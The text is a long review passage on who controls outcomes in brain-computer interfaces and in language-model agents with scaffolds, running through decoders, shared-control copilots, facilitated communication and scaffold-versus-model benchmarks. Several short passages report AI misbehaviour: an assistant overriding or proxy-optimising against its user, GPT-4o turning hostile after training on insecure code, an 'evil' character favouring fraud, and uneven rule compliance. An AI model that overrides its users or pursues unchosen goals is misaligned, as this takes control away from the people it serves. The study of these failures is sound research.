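Here n(t) is the neural activity at step t and v(t) is the cursor's velocity. A carries over part of the previous velocity, which keeps the movement smooth, and K determines how the neural activity changes the velocity.

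To find A and K, engineers need examples of neural activity paired with the movement the user intended at the time. If an animal can move, engineers can use its actual movements. In *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces*, a monkey hit about 480 targets per session by hand while researchers recorded its brain activity and its finger and wrist movements. Paralysed people can't supply such recordings of movement, so engineers have to get the intended movements some other way.

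One solution is to assume them. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*, describe how the ReFIT decoder does this with monkeys:

1. The monkey reaches for targets with its arm, and engineers fit a first decoder to the recordings.
2. The monkey steers a cursor with this decoder, which makes mistakes.
3. The engineers rotate each recorded cursor velocity so that it points straight at the target.
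4. They fit a new decoder to the same neural activity, paired with the rotated velocities.

If the cursor moved right at 5 cm per second while the target was directly above it, the third step records an intention to move up at 5 cm per second. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* reports that retraining a neural-network decoder on assumed intentions improved its performance by 35% over three days of tests with two animals.

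Merel and colleagues call the source of the assumed movements an "intention-oracle". Only the oracle has access to the target's position, so after training the decoder has to rely on the neural activity and the cursor's current state. The assumption still affects every later movement because it determined the decoder's weights.

A decoder with one weight shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. Let the signal n be +1 when the user intends to move right and −1 when the user intends to move left, and let the decoder output v = w·n. The engineers label every moment with the direction of the target, but in a fraction q of moments the user intends the opposite. The weight with the smallest squared error is then

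w = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If q is 0.1, the cursor goes the right way at 80% of the intended speed. If q is 1, the user always tries to avoid the target, so w is −1 and the decoder reverses every movement. The cursor then reaches every target, and anyone who looked only at the score would think the decoder served its user perfectly.

Assuming that the user is always trying to move toward the target is reasonable in the laboratory, where monkeys that get juice for hitting targets almost certainly try to hit them. It is riskier at home, where people pause, change their minds or steer around obstacles.

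### Learning by the brain

The brain can also adapt to a decoder that stays the same. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz let monkeys see a meter whose needle followed the firing rate of a single neuron in their motor cortex, and rewarded them for moving the needle, which they learned to do. The rule connecting the neuron to the needle did not change, so the learning must have happened in the animals.

In *Emergence of a stable cortical map for neuroprosthetic control* (2009), Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena followed the same small groups of neurons in two monkeys for many days and kept the decoder fixed. Control improved, and the neurons settled into a pattern of activity that the monkeys could recall at the start of each day. When the researchers shuffled the decoder's weights, performance collapsed, but with practice the monkeys learned the shuffled decoder too, which the researchers could not have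 found by applying shuffled weights to old recordings.

Some changes to a decoder are far harder to learn than others. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) recorded groups of neurons in monkeys' motor cortex and found that the neurons' joint activity stayed close to a space with far fewer dimensions than there were neurons. They called this space the intrinsic manifold. Monkeys could learn a new decoder within a few hundred trials if it used patterns inside the manifold, but generally made little progress within a session if it required patterns outside it.

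For example, suppose two neurons' firing rates relative to baseline, f1 and f2, are always equal. The original decoder sets the cursor's velocity to f1 + f2. If the experimenter changes this to −(f1 + f2), the monkey can already produce every pattern it needs and only has to swap the ones it uses for each direction. If the new rule is f1 − f2, the cursor will not move until the monkey can vary the two rates separately.

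The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a later study of such learning, which found that monkeys reused their existing neural patterns and attached them to different movements. New patterns can appear, but they seem to take days of gradual training.

The monkeys may not need to change the connections in their motor cortex. If a new decoder turns every movement 45 degrees clockwise, a monkey can compensate by aiming 45 degrees anticlockwise. Motor cortex would then respond to each aim as it did before, and the learning would be in whatever selects the aim. The word "intention" also becomes ambiguous, because the monkey aims up and to the left in order to move the cursor up. ReFIT would label the monkey's neural activity "up", which matches where it wants the cursor to go but not the movement it is attempting.

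### When brain and decoder both adapt

Most practical decoders have to adapt because electrodes shift and signals change. Nallani and Shah (2025), in *Dual-Timescale Hebbian Accumulators for Online Spiking Neural Network Decoding*, tested an adaptive decoder on 96 simulated neurons that steered a cursor. After 150 reaches, which took less than 0.3 seconds on average, they reassigned the preferred movement directions of 90% of the neurons. The adaptive decoder returned to nearly that time within 15 to 20 reaches, while two neural-network decoders with fixed weights stayed above 1.5 seconds. The recovery took place in the decoder, but its learning rule needs the correct velocity at every step, which a paralysed person cannot provide as a simulation can.

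With real users, both the user and the decoder may change. Maneeshika Madduri and colleagues studied this in 2026 using electrodes on the forearm, which recorded signals from muscles rather than directly from the brain. Participants tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder kept adapting. Gillam (2026) explains in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the team modelled the user and the decoder as players in a cooperative game, each adjusting its strategy to the other. The model let the team predict how changes to the decoder's algorithm would affect performance.

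Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts that the decoder's settings affected the combined system but doubts that the data show how the user adapted. Madduri's team divided each session into windows with a fixed decoder and, for each window, fitted a linear relation between the task state and the user's muscle activity. They interpreted changes in this relation as changes in the user.

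A linear fit can mistake a change in the decoder for a change in the user's rule if that rule is not linear. Suppose muscle activity always equals the square of the cursor's distance from the target. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of 1 if all the distances in a window are 1, and a slope of 2 if they are all 2. A worse decoder that increased the distances from 1 to 2 would therefore double the slope, although the user's rule had not changed. Waggoner's proof covers the opposite mistake, in which a user's rule varies within each window but the variations cancel out, so the estimate is the same as for a user whose rule never changes.

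Neither possibility shows that Madduri's participants failed to adapt. If a user's rule is linear and noise is low, the fitted slope will be right whatever distances occur. Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder, independent of the user's actions, which would help to separate the user's response from the effects of the loop.

### Sharing control with an assistant

Some interfaces add an assistant that guesses the user's goal and helps to reach it. The simplest way to combine the two is to blend their commands:

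command = (1 − a)·user + a·assistant

The number a lies between 0 (the user has full control) and 1 (the assistant does). Suppose one cup stands to the left of a robot hand and another to the right. The user wants the cup on the left and sends −1, but the assistant guesses that the user wants the cup on the right and sends +1. The combined command is then 2a − 1.

| a | Command | What the hand does |
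|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | Moves left, but more slowly than the user wants |
| 0.5 | 0 | Does not move |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | Moves right |

If both cups also stand some distance ahead, the sideways commands cancel at a = 0.5 and the hand goes forward between the cups, a path neither the user nor the assistant chose. When both choose the cup on the right, the command is +1 for every value of a, so success doesn't show which of them was in control.

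The assistant may also mistake its own influence for evidence of the user's goal. At a = 0.8 the hand moves right, and an assistant that infers the goal from the hand's movement will assign a higher probability to the right-hand cup. It should infer the goal from the user's decoded command alone. Even then, a sudden change in the command may mean that the user has changed goals or that the signal is noisy (*Robot Trajectron V2*, 2025). An assistant with more authority filters out more noise, but it also resists real changes of goal.

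Engineers use the same blending rule to train decoders. Merel and colleagues describe "assisted decoding", in which the oracle that knows the target supplies part of each command, a share that shrinks as training continues. This makes early practice less frustrating, but good performance then may be due more to the oracle than to the user.

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, replaced constant blending with occasional intervention. Their assistant, or copilot, does not know the user's goal. It takes over only if

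Q(s, c | g) > Q(s, p | g) for every possible goal g

where s is the situation, c is the copilot's action, p is the person's action, and Q is an estimate of the future reward if g is the goal. Moving towards the left cup is good for one of the two possible goals, so the copilot leaves the user alone. Driving the hand into the table is bad for both, so it intervenes. In tests with the game Lunar Lander, which did not involve brain signals, people performed better with this copilot and reported more autonomy than with one that was always active.

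But somebody has to specify the possible goals. If the list contains only the two cups, the copilot will override a user who wants to push one off the table.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues added an AI copilot to a brain–computer interface. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the four participants, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down, wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to new positions. The copilot used the decoded movements and a camera to infer what the participants were trying to do.

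*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the participants without impairments hit targets 2.1 times as fast on average with the copilot, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant could not complete the robot-arm task without the copilot, but with it had a 93% success rate and finished in about six and a half minutes.

These gains are large, but they come from only four people and do not show how much each part contributed. Choosing one of eight targets takes three bits of information and choosing one of four blocks takes two, so a user could in principle supply only the choice and leave the copilot to work out nearly all of the movement. That may be the right division of labour for someone who wants a block moved, but it is important to know that the choice came from the user. Replacing the brain signals with noise would show how often the copilot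 succeeds without the user's input.

### Words that a language model supplies

Speech decoders get help from a language model, which judges which sentences are likely in English. The two sources of evidence combine roughly by Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | signals) ∝ P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right depends on the user's brain activity and the second on the language model. Suppose a user tries to say "I can't come". The neural signals favour "can't" over "can" by three to one, but the language model assigns "I can come" five times the probability of "I can't come". The combined odds are five to three in favour of "can", so the screen shows the opposite of what the user meant. The decoder would have chosen "can't" if the neural signals had favoured it by ten to one.

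*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence about such systems in daily life. The participant, T15, is a man with ALS, which has left him paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. He has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. A neural network turns their signals into probabilities for speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and language models turn these into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute.

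When T15 copied sentences from a screen, the latest version got 99.2% of words right. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) gives error rates of 25.6% for a 50-word vocabulary in 2021 and 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary in 2023, though with different participants.

Free conversation was harder. T15 rated 53.3% of sentences completely correct and another 26.1% mostly correct, and he corrected 12.9% himself. He mostly spoke silently at home, and in copying tests silent speech was 96.5% accurate. At that rate, if errors were independent, a sentence of average length, about 11 words, would be completely correct about 68% of the time. The difference between 68% and 53.3% may come from tiredness, changing topics, long utterances and earlier versions of the software.

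A decoded sentence can be fluent and still contain errors. T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener could not have told which part was wrong. The text can also change after he stops speaking, because a large language model then rescores the candidate sentences. The final version takes a median of 1.8 seconds.

T15 can still move his eyes, however, so he can correct and rate the decoded sentences by looking at buttons on the screen. Card and colleagues pretrained the decoder only on sentences that he had copied or confirmed as correct, so his own judgement replaces some of the guesswork that ReFIT needs.

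### Control and the feeling of control

A user controls an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if the user had intended something else. In the example with the cups, when a = 0.8 and the assistant chooses the cup on the right, a user who wants that cup gets it. But the hand would have gone there even if the user had wanted the cup on the left, so the user did not control which cup the hand approached.

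Nathan Evans and colleagues (2015) found, in *Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions*, that people judge whether they caused a movement largely by whether it looks like the one they intended. A copilot that correctly guesses the intended movement can therefore give the user a strong feeling of control.

Users can also feel less in control than they are. In *What Holds Back Brain-Computer Interfaces?* (2026), people with cerebral palsy played games that sometimes gave them hidden help. The help spared them from confronting their difficulties, but some began to doubt that the results were their own. One suspected the researchers of tampering and said, "you turned off control so it wouldn't jump". Asking users how much control they feel therefore helps judge their experience, but it can't replace a test of what they control.

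### Authorship and responsibility

Authorship concerns whether a message expresses what the user meant. People can be the authors of words that someone else drafted, such as a politician's speech, if they understand the words and are free to reject them. A user who reads and approves a sentence that the system completed has a similar claim to authorship, but the claim is much weaker if the user accepts the sentence because correcting it is too tiring.

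*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) proposes calling the output "co-expression" when a system paraphrases, summarises or continues what a user says. It also recommends showing users how confident the system is and letting them undo its changes quickly.

An assistant that learns from which suggestions users accept can make the problem worse. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warns of "neuroadaptive overfitting", in which the assistance keeps adapting to a short-term measure, such as how quickly users accept its suggestions, while something they care about more gets worse. The assistant then has its own target, which the user never chose. To detect this, Nagarajan suggests feeding the same decoded neural evidence to several versions of the assistant and comparing how strongly users endorse the results as their own. Because the neural evidence is identical, any difference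 in endorsement must come from the assistance.

Philosophers disagree about when the result of using a brain–computer interface is the user's action. Donald Davidson held that an action is an event that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way, and that people do everything they do by moving their bodies. But a paralysed user may not move their body at all. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2019), by Steffen Steinert and colleagues, asks whether a motionless person can be acting. Jennifer Hornsby's account handles this case more easily because she identifies an action with the agent's trying to do something, which normally makes muscles contract but could make a cursor move instead.

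Davidson's phrase "in the right way" still matters when an assistant helps choose the action. If a user wants a particular cup and the assistant happens to pick it without using the user's signals, the result matches the desire but was not caused by it. Elizabeth Anscombe proposed another test, that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. T15 knows without observation what he is trying to say, but he has to read the screen to find out which words the language model chose.

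Control alone does not determine who is responsible. Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man who decides on his own to do something, unaware that someone would have forced him to decide the same way if he had hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought him responsible because the other person never intervened. A copilot like that of McMahan and colleagues resembles this other person whenever it leaves the user's action alone. An assistant that blends its commands with the user's differs because it contributes to every movement.

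Frankfurt's argument suggests judging responsibility by what actually produced the outcome. If a speech decoder prints a threat that its user never meant, the user is not to blame for it. The user may become partly responsible, however, if they notice the error and send the message anyway. Clinicians, developers and institutions may share responsibility, for example if they knew that the language model often produced such errors and gave the user no way to stop them.

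### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication shows how badly people can misjudge authorship. In this method, which became popular around 1990, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Many people with severe disabilities seemed to type fluent messages, and their families and helpers were convinced that the words came from the disabled people themselves.

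In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested whether typed answers came from 12 people with autism or from the helpers who assisted their typing. They showed a picture to each member of a pair and asked the person with autism to type what was in it. Neither could see the other's picture, and sometimes the pictures were different. The people with autism typed the right answer only when the helper had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, every typed answer that named one of them named the helper's.

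The helpers were generally sincere. In a 2003 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, volunteers acted as helpers for a person who they believed could hear questions through headphones. That person heard none of the questions, yet the volunteers mostly produced correct answers to easy ones and gave the other person much of the credit. Helpers can therefore write messages without feeling that they are the ones writing.

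The case of Rom Houben illustrates the difference between agency and authorship. Doctors had long thought Houben, a Belgian man, was unconscious, but brain scans suggested that he was aware. In 2009, newspapers printed messages that he had apparently typed with a helper. The neurologist Steven Laureys then had people show Houben objects while the helper was out of the room, and the messages typed afterwards did not name them. Houben could have been fully conscious, with wishes of his own, and still not have written any of the messages. Similarly, connecting a person to a brain–computer interface doesn't guarantee that the output is theirs.

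### Testing with information that the assistant lacks

Wheeler's experiment suggests a test for decoders and copilots. An experimenter chooses one of N targets at random and reveals it only to the user. Because the choice is unrelated to anything else the assistant receives, such as camera images or earlier text, an assistant that ignores the user's signals has at most a 1/N chance of being right on a single attempt, however intelligent it is. If the system does reliably better than that, information about the target must have come through the user's signals.

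*To the Noise and Back* (2023) uses this arrangement to test a copilot with simulated tasks, giving the goal only to the pilot. Adding a misleading cue for the assistant makes the test more demanding. Here is how it would work with the two cups:

| User's cue | Assistant's cue | Result if the user determines the choice | Result if the assistant determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Left |
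| Left | None | Left | Left or right by chance |
| Left | Right | Left | Right |

The first row does not distinguish the two, although most demonstrations use that situation. The second measures how well the user's signals work when nothing competes with them, so it shows whether a failure in the third row comes from the assistant or from poor signals. Researchers could also gradually strengthen the misleading cue to find the point at which the assistant starts to override the user.

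T15's copying test already meets part of this standard, because the language model is not given the sentence on the screen. But ordinary sentences are partly predictable, and test sentences may also have appeared in training. In one decoder that turns brain signals into a voice as the user attempts to speak, sentences in the general test had appeared an average of 6.94 times in training, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). A better test would use new sentences with unlikely words, or ask the user to describe an object that nobody else has seen while the language model receives a prompt about a different one.

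Even a system that passes may be responding to something other than intention. If the left cup lights up, the user's brain will respond to the light, and a decoder could detect that response even if the user has no wish to pick up the cup. To separate the two, the experimenter can sometimes ask the user to take the cup that did not light up. The decoder has probably detected the response to the light if the hand goes to the lit cup, but it has followed the user's choice if the hand goes to the other one.

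## Goals in language models with agent scaffolds

A person who gives a task to a language-model agent usually states the goal in a sentence, so it is easy to see where the goal enters the system. It is harder to say what then pursues it, because the model and the scaffold both contribute to every step. (Many recent papers call the scaffold a "harness".)

### One task through the loop

Suppose a user types: "Find the cheapest direct flight from Oslo to Rome on Friday and hold a seat."

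1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing this sentence, some standing instructions and a list of tools, including one that searches for flights and one that holds a seat.
2. The model produces text. It contains a short plan and a request to search for Friday's flights.
3. The scaffold parses the request, checks that the search is permitted and runs it.
4. The search returns a flight with a stop for €140 and direct flights for €180 and €210. The scaffold adds these results to its record and sends the model a new prompt with the whole record.
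5. The model requests a hold on the €180 flight. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the confirmation to the record.
6. The model reports that the seat is held and requests no further tool, which the scaffold treats as the end. It would also have stopped the task after a fixed number of steps.

| | In the scaffold | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's sentence, copied into each prompt | Whatever makes the output serve that sentence, along with other tendencies from training |
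| Memory | The record of the task and any saved notes | General knowledge in the weights, and temporary internal states for the text so far |
| Plan | The plan's text, once the model has written it | Internal states that prepare later output |
| Decision to stop | Limits on steps, time and length, and the rule for recognising a final answer | The output that announces the end |

Part of a plan can exist in the model before any text expresses it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A pattern representing "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote any of the second line, and the line ended in that word. If a scaffold switched to another model after the first two words of that line, the new model would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line differently.

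The decision to stop can depend on the scaffold in ways that users never see. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in three programming scaffolds. When a response exceeded the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. This is probably part of why the model's success rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this difference could be due to chance.

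### Control outside and inside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* names the boundary between model and scaffold after Descartes's division between mind and body, but makes no claim about minds. The model first learned to predict text. Much of that text records how people solve problems, so good predictions often describe useful actions. The scaffold is the software that carries out those actions.

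The paper contrasts this arrangement with the brain, where prediction evolved because it helped to control behaviour. Dense connections join the parts of a brain that predict to the parts that move the body, whereas a language model and its scaffold exchange only text. The model's internal states might reflect doubt about whether a flight is direct, but the scaffold cannot respond to this doubt unless the model outputs it in a form that the scaffold recognises.

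This narrow connection makes agents sensitive to details such as the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool request. It can also hide ability, so a model may appear incapable of a task until someone fixes a small fault in the scaffold.

In the paper's terms, control is "exogenous" when software or people outside the model set goals, grant permissions, manage memory and decide when to stop, and "endogenous" when the model has learned to do these things itself. Designers can keep nearly all control outside the model, as when it only advises people who then act. They can also train a single system to perceive, remember and act with little surrounding software. External control is easier to inspect and change, but a model that has learned to control itself may handle unexpected situations better.

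The software boundary between a model and its scaffold does not determine which of them controls the system's behavior. Developers increasingly train models on the results of multi-step tool use, so the models learn rules that programmers used to write into the scaffold. For example, a scaffold may still contain a stopping rule that never takes effect because the model has learned to stop first.

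*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes putting all the agency in the scaffold. The model would only make predictions, without favouring those that bring about particular results. Auditable code would choose the actions, so people could inspect the system's goals. But the paper warns that training the predictor on the downstream effects of its own outputs would bring back the pressure to steer events. Since many developers now train their models in roughly this way, reading the scaffold is not enough to find all of an agent's goals.

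### Learning without changing the weights

By the standard applied to neural cultures, a model with frozen weights does not learn, because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities for the next word. But the system around it can learn by changing the prompt.

Some of these changes last only as long as the task. If a search fails because the date is in the wrong format, the error message goes into the next prompt and the model can correct the request. The model adapts within a context, and the adaptation is lost once the record is gone.

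A scaffold can make the change last by saving a note about the date format and including it in future prompts. The composite has then learned through a change in its collection of notes. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on written instructions and photographs. Deleting the notes would remove what the system had learned, and giving them to another model might transfer some of it.

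Programs can also improve the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods. ADAS searches through designs for agent systems, Meta-Harness searches for better scaffold code, and Agentic Context Engineering improves the material in the prompt. AHE raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. Some of that gain could be luck, since ten identical runs on a different programming benchmark varied by as much as six points. But the scaffolds AHE produced also helped models from other families, which suggests that some of what they contain is generally useful.

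The search program in such a system plays the same role as the one that chose encoder settings for Zhou and colleagues' neural cultures. It keeps whatever scores well, so the score it uses helps determine what the agent later does.

A model may also need a familiar scaffold to make full use of what it has learned in its weights. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Models without this training varied far less between scaffolds.

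### Swapping the scaffold and swapping the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to a different scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a scaffold designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one.

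Other comparisons found larger differences between models than between scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and estimated that the gap between the best and worst language model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. Scores on the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, which Liu and Han discuss, also varied more between models than between scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports large effects from both the model and the scaffold, though its comparison between models spans a major upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

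| Source | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8.7 points | 45.1 points |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 15.6 points | 24.2 points |

The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. On average, the best and worst models in the same scaffold were 20 points apart, and the best and worst scaffolds for the same model were 10 points apart. Without the two small models that ran locally, these averages fall to 6.7 and 6.6, so among models of similar ability, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. This fits a cautious version of the claim by Zhang and colleagues,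 who limit it to comparable models.

No scaffold was best for all ten models. Kimi-K3 scored 69.5 in OpenCode and 60.0 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in both. Some large effects may also come from a poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark rather than from the scaffold itself. Liu and Han mention one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A faulty connection can hide what a component is able to do, as can a readout with its moves reversed.

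Most of these comparisons used a single run, so they include random variation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold setting changed GPT-4o's result on 15 customer-service tasks by the equivalent of four tasks. Random variation between single trials was equivalent to about two tasks.

Liu and Han therefore compared scaffold changes with identical reruns. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on 45 difficult programming tasks and measured the share of tasks that changed between success and failure. The median share was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of scaffold and 26% after a change of model. This is the best evidence so far that the choice among well-made programming scaffolds usually matters little. But it does not show that agents can work without a scaffold, since all three let the model read files, run programs and see the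 results.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a system reserves the right seat on a flight in 60% of attempts. The model alone succeeds in 10%, perhaps because it sometimes guesses the right flight and the user then reserves the seat. The success rate is zero with the scaffold alone and with neither part.

One way to divide the credit is to add the parts in every possible order and average what each part contributes. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value.

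| Order | Model adds | Scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 10 points | 50 points |
| Scaffold first | 60 points | 0 points |
| Average | 35 points | 25 points |

The model gets 35 points and the scaffold gets 25. The model produces 10 of these 60 points by itself, and the other 50 appear only when the two work together. Splitting those 50 points equally is a convention that treats the parts alike, but the results don't require it.

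*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses another convention, which gives a different answer. It divides the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs, and counts the interaction as part of the "harness share". In the flight example, that share would be 51%. If the interaction were counted as part of the model's share instead, the model's share would be 75%.

These figures do not show whose goal the system pursues. If the user asked for the most expensive direct flight instead, the system would behave quite differently but might be just as likely to succeed. The success rates would then still be 0, 10, 0 and 60%, and the credit would still be 35 and 25 points. The calculation would also give the same result if nobody mentioned price because the developer had trained the model always to choose the cheapest flight, although the goal would then come from the weights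 instead of the user's request. The scaffold can receive its 25 points just for supplying a working search tool.

### Candidates for the agent

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. On this view, a scaffold gives an existing agent better tools, much as a telephone helps a travel agent.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers makes the more limited claim that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having that desire, whether or not it has a mind. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), Chalmers admits that such states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

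Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a "thread", a series of steps of computation in which each step receives the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue even if the company switches models halfway through. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, Chalmers does not identify the quasi-agent with the model because a model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The quasi-agent is not a computer either, because one conversation may move between data centres and one processor may handle many conversations at once.

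Congdon objects that one could switch models after every word and probably still get a coherent conversation. If so, little besides the text holds the thread together. Beckmann and Butlin reply to a similar worry by pointing to the internal states that a model computes for earlier words and reuses for later ones. These states contain much more than the transcript does, including plans such as the one for "rabbit", but a new model has to compute its own from the text. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the "virtual instance", which is one model's part in one conversation, and say that a conversation with two models involves two minds, if it involves any.

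Scaffolds make both views harder to apply. When a record grows too long, many scaffolds replace it with a summary, so the next step receives only part of the history. Some also start several copies of the model on different parts of a task. It is then unclear whether one thread has continued, split or ended, although the user may still see one agent working on one goal.

Another candidate is the character the model plays. Training and standing instructions make most commercial models behave as a helpful assistant, but they can play other characters. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, whereas models trained on secure code gave none. Later studies traced this change to directions in the model's internal activity that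 correspond to character traits. Strengthening these directions produced the behaviour, and weakening them suppressed it.

A model's apparent preferences seem to change with its character. One study found a direction in a model's activations that reflected how much the model favoured a task. For the usual assistant, it was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but for an "evil" character it was strong for the fraudulent email. Beckmann and Butlin regard a character within one conversation, and a character that recurs across many, as serious alternatives to the virtual instance, but they do not conclude that the agent must be a character.

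Zhang and colleagues treat the running system as the agent. They describe the scaffold as a controller and the model as a component that responds only to the input the controller gives it. They attribute the system's ability to recover from errors to the scaffold, which goes too far. The scaffold can return an error message, but in most agents the model's output determines what to try next. Their argument does support counting both as parts of the agent, because neither could complete the loop without the other.

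Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents at all. They apply the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had proposed:

- Individuality: a language model does not produce or maintain itself, and its own activity does not affect its weights.
- Normativity: its standards come from a training process that others designed, and nothing is at stake for the model if it fails.
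- Interactional asymmetry: it acts only when a prompt arrives, although a scaffold that feeds its output back to it can partly overcome this.

They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose. At the time, they could also point out that scaffolded agents did much worse than people on practical tests, but this is no longer true of many tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 93% of 391 programming tasks in each of the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tried. The main argument does not depend on performance, however, because a very capable agent could still fail all three conditions.

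### What the behaviour supports

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by defining goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model would average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it could. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can.

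Everitt and colleagues tested each model on parts of the task separately to estimate how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. In the block task, a model could measure a block's height any number of times, but each measurement had some random error. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once.

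Models that scored high on one of the four main tasks tended to score high on the others and to be more persistent in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues ran these experiments in March and April 2025 without elaborate scaffolds, so the scores are out of date. A modern scaffold might require the model to take several measurements.

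The consistency across tasks suggests that how much effort goes into a goal depends partly on the model. This partly supports the view that the model is the agent. But the goal came from the prompt every time. A model could have a stable tendency to work hard on whatever someone asks without having any goal that persists between conversations.

Liu and Han found other tendencies that persist when the scaffold changes. They compared which files an agent edited in two attempts at the same programming task, using a measure that is 1 for identical sets of files. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the scaffold changed and 0.74 when the model changed. So the same model mostly edited the same files in different scaffolds, even though they gave it different tools. But changing the model also made only a small difference, perhaps because each task largely determines which files need editing.

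Compliance with rules can be less stable across scaffolds. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases involving rules of conduct for banks. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6% of cases correct. It was the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policy. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, did about equally well in every scaffold. These scores alone do not distinguish a failure to find the policy from an intention to break it, but they do show that one cannot always infer a tendency to follow rules from the model alone.

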